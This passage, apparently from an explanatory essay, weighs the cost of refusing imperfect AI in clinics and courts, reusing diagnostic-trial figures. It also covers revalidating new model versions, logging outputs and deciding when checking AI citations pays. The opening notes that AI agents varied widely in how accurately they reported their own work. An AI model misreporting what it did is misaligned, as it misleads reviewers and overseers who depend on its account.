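Even if agents completed more work, people would still need to check it just as carefully, because agents with similar benchmark scores differed widely in how accurately they reported what they had done. For now, a journal that accepts papers written with AI would need the code and run logs, software to trace each number to its source, and an automatic lookup of every reference. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the experiment answers the question, which software can't yet judge reliably.

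### The cost of refusing

An imperfect AI system can be better than the person who would otherwise do the work. When it is, a hospital that waits for near-perfect AI harms patients it could have helped, and these patients are harder to notice than those harmed by an AI's mistake.

Chanda and colleagues' figures support this argument. The third row below follows from their counts of who was right before the doctors saw the advice, but it doesn't appear in their paper.

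| Who decided | Wrong decisions out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 |
| Doctors who had seen CORA's answer | 128 |
| CORA's answer every time | 92 |

If the clinic rejected CORA because of the 23 right answers it turned into wrong ones, it would also lose the 110 corrections. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if a new error were, on average, almost five times as harmful as an error that CORA prevented. The doctors would have done even better if they had always accepted CORA's answer.

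Other trials have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helps doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

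These results don't show that a hospital should let AI make decisions by itself. The questions in these studies came with the relevant facts already selected, whereas a doctor has to notice that the patient is limping or has left something out. CORA was also tested on questions from public benchmarks, which may have been in the underlying model's training data. A model from the same family, using CORA's search tool, answered 62.2% of questions correctly on case reports published after its training. Those questions had no answer options, so the figure isn't directly comparable with CORA's benchmark results, but it gives reason to doubt that CORA would be right as often with new patients.

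Human success also falls as tasks get longer, so the 99% horizon isn't an argument for preferring people. In Hamilton's fit to METR's data, a person with the same 50% horizon as an AI agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. A fair comparison needs both to do the same work under the same conditions, including the tiredness and time pressure of an ordinary day.

In law, the alternative to AI depends on who is using it. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may otherwise get no help at all, so a ban on chatbots could harm that person more than an occasional false citation would. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* could easily have used AI and then read the cases. The argument against refusing AI supports using it where it does better than people, but it doesn't justify skipping a check that takes a few minutes.

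### What a new version requires

A clinic that has tested an AI system can't assume that the next version will perform the same way. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that any finding reliably applies only to the particular runs of the particular model that researchers tested. Users of a commercial service may not learn that the system has changed.

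Changing only the model inside a product can greatly affect its accuracy. On the recent case reports, CORA answered 80.5% of questions correctly with GPT-5 and 60.2% with Google's Gemma 3, using the same search tool and library of sources. A company could switch from GPT-5 to Gemma 3 to save money without changing the product's name or look.

Such changes come often. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) used more than 108,000 papers to track how long scientists kept using 62 language models as research tools. She defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and finds that it shrank by 23% with each later release year. At that rate, a model released four years after another would last about a third as long. The study may exaggerate the trend because its data end in 2025 and it leaves out models whose use was still rising, which excludes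 the recent models most likely to last. Still, a laboratory that begins a five-year project should expect to replace its model at least once.

Each replacement calls for a new test on the laboratory's own cases. If a model makes no errors on 300 independent cases, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. The reasoning is that a model with a 1% error rate would get through 300 cases without an error only 5% of the time:

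0.99^300 = 0.05

The laboratory would need about 3,000 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. The cases also have to be like those it will meet in practice, since 300 easy ones would prove very little.

A log makes it possible to trace faults that occur between tests. For each output, it should record the date, the exact version, the system prompt, the settings and tools, the input and the name of whoever checked the answer. The faults that Anthropic confirmed in 2025 and 2026 affected its services while the models' names stayed the same, so they could not have been traced from the model's name alone. A hospital that learns of a fault weeks later can use the logged dates and settings to find the patients about whom the system may have given wrong answers.

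For scientists who need a model that won't change, Michaelov and colleagues recommend using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and keeping a copy. This takes computing power and may mean using a weaker model. They also recommend reporting the hardware and software, because the same parameters can behave differently on another setup. Scientists who have to use a closed service should at least report the approximate version and the date.

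There are few formal requirements. In medicine, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites the US Food and Drug Administration's recommendations for managing AI software in medical devices throughout its life. These are poorly suited to doctors who choose to open a general chatbot, as those in the Pakistani trial could. In science, Michaelov and colleagues know of only one policy on closed models at any research venue. That policy, from ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language technology conferences, asks reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. It doesn't tell authors which version details to report.

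Some uses need less work. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for producing candidate solutions that someone can verify separately. A lawyer who uses a court database to read every case a model suggests doesn't need to validate the model, and a mathematician with a computer-checked proof doesn't need to know which version of the model wrote it.

Where checking is possible but takes time, the cost of an error should decide how much of it to do. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors that the check catches, L the loss from an error that gets through, and k the cost of the check. Checking pays when

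e × c × L > k

Suppose a model invents 3% of its citations and a check catches 95% of the fakes. If each fake that gets through costs $3,000, the median amount US courts have ordered in Vaquill's count of cases involving lawyers, then checking one citation is worth about $86. If the model invents only 0.1%, the check is worth less than $3, which would pay for an automatic lookup but not for ten minutes of a lawyer's time. But a fake citation can lead to more than a fine, and in *Flycatcher* the client lost the whole case. If such a loss came to $300,000, the check would be worth $285 even at the 0.1% rate.
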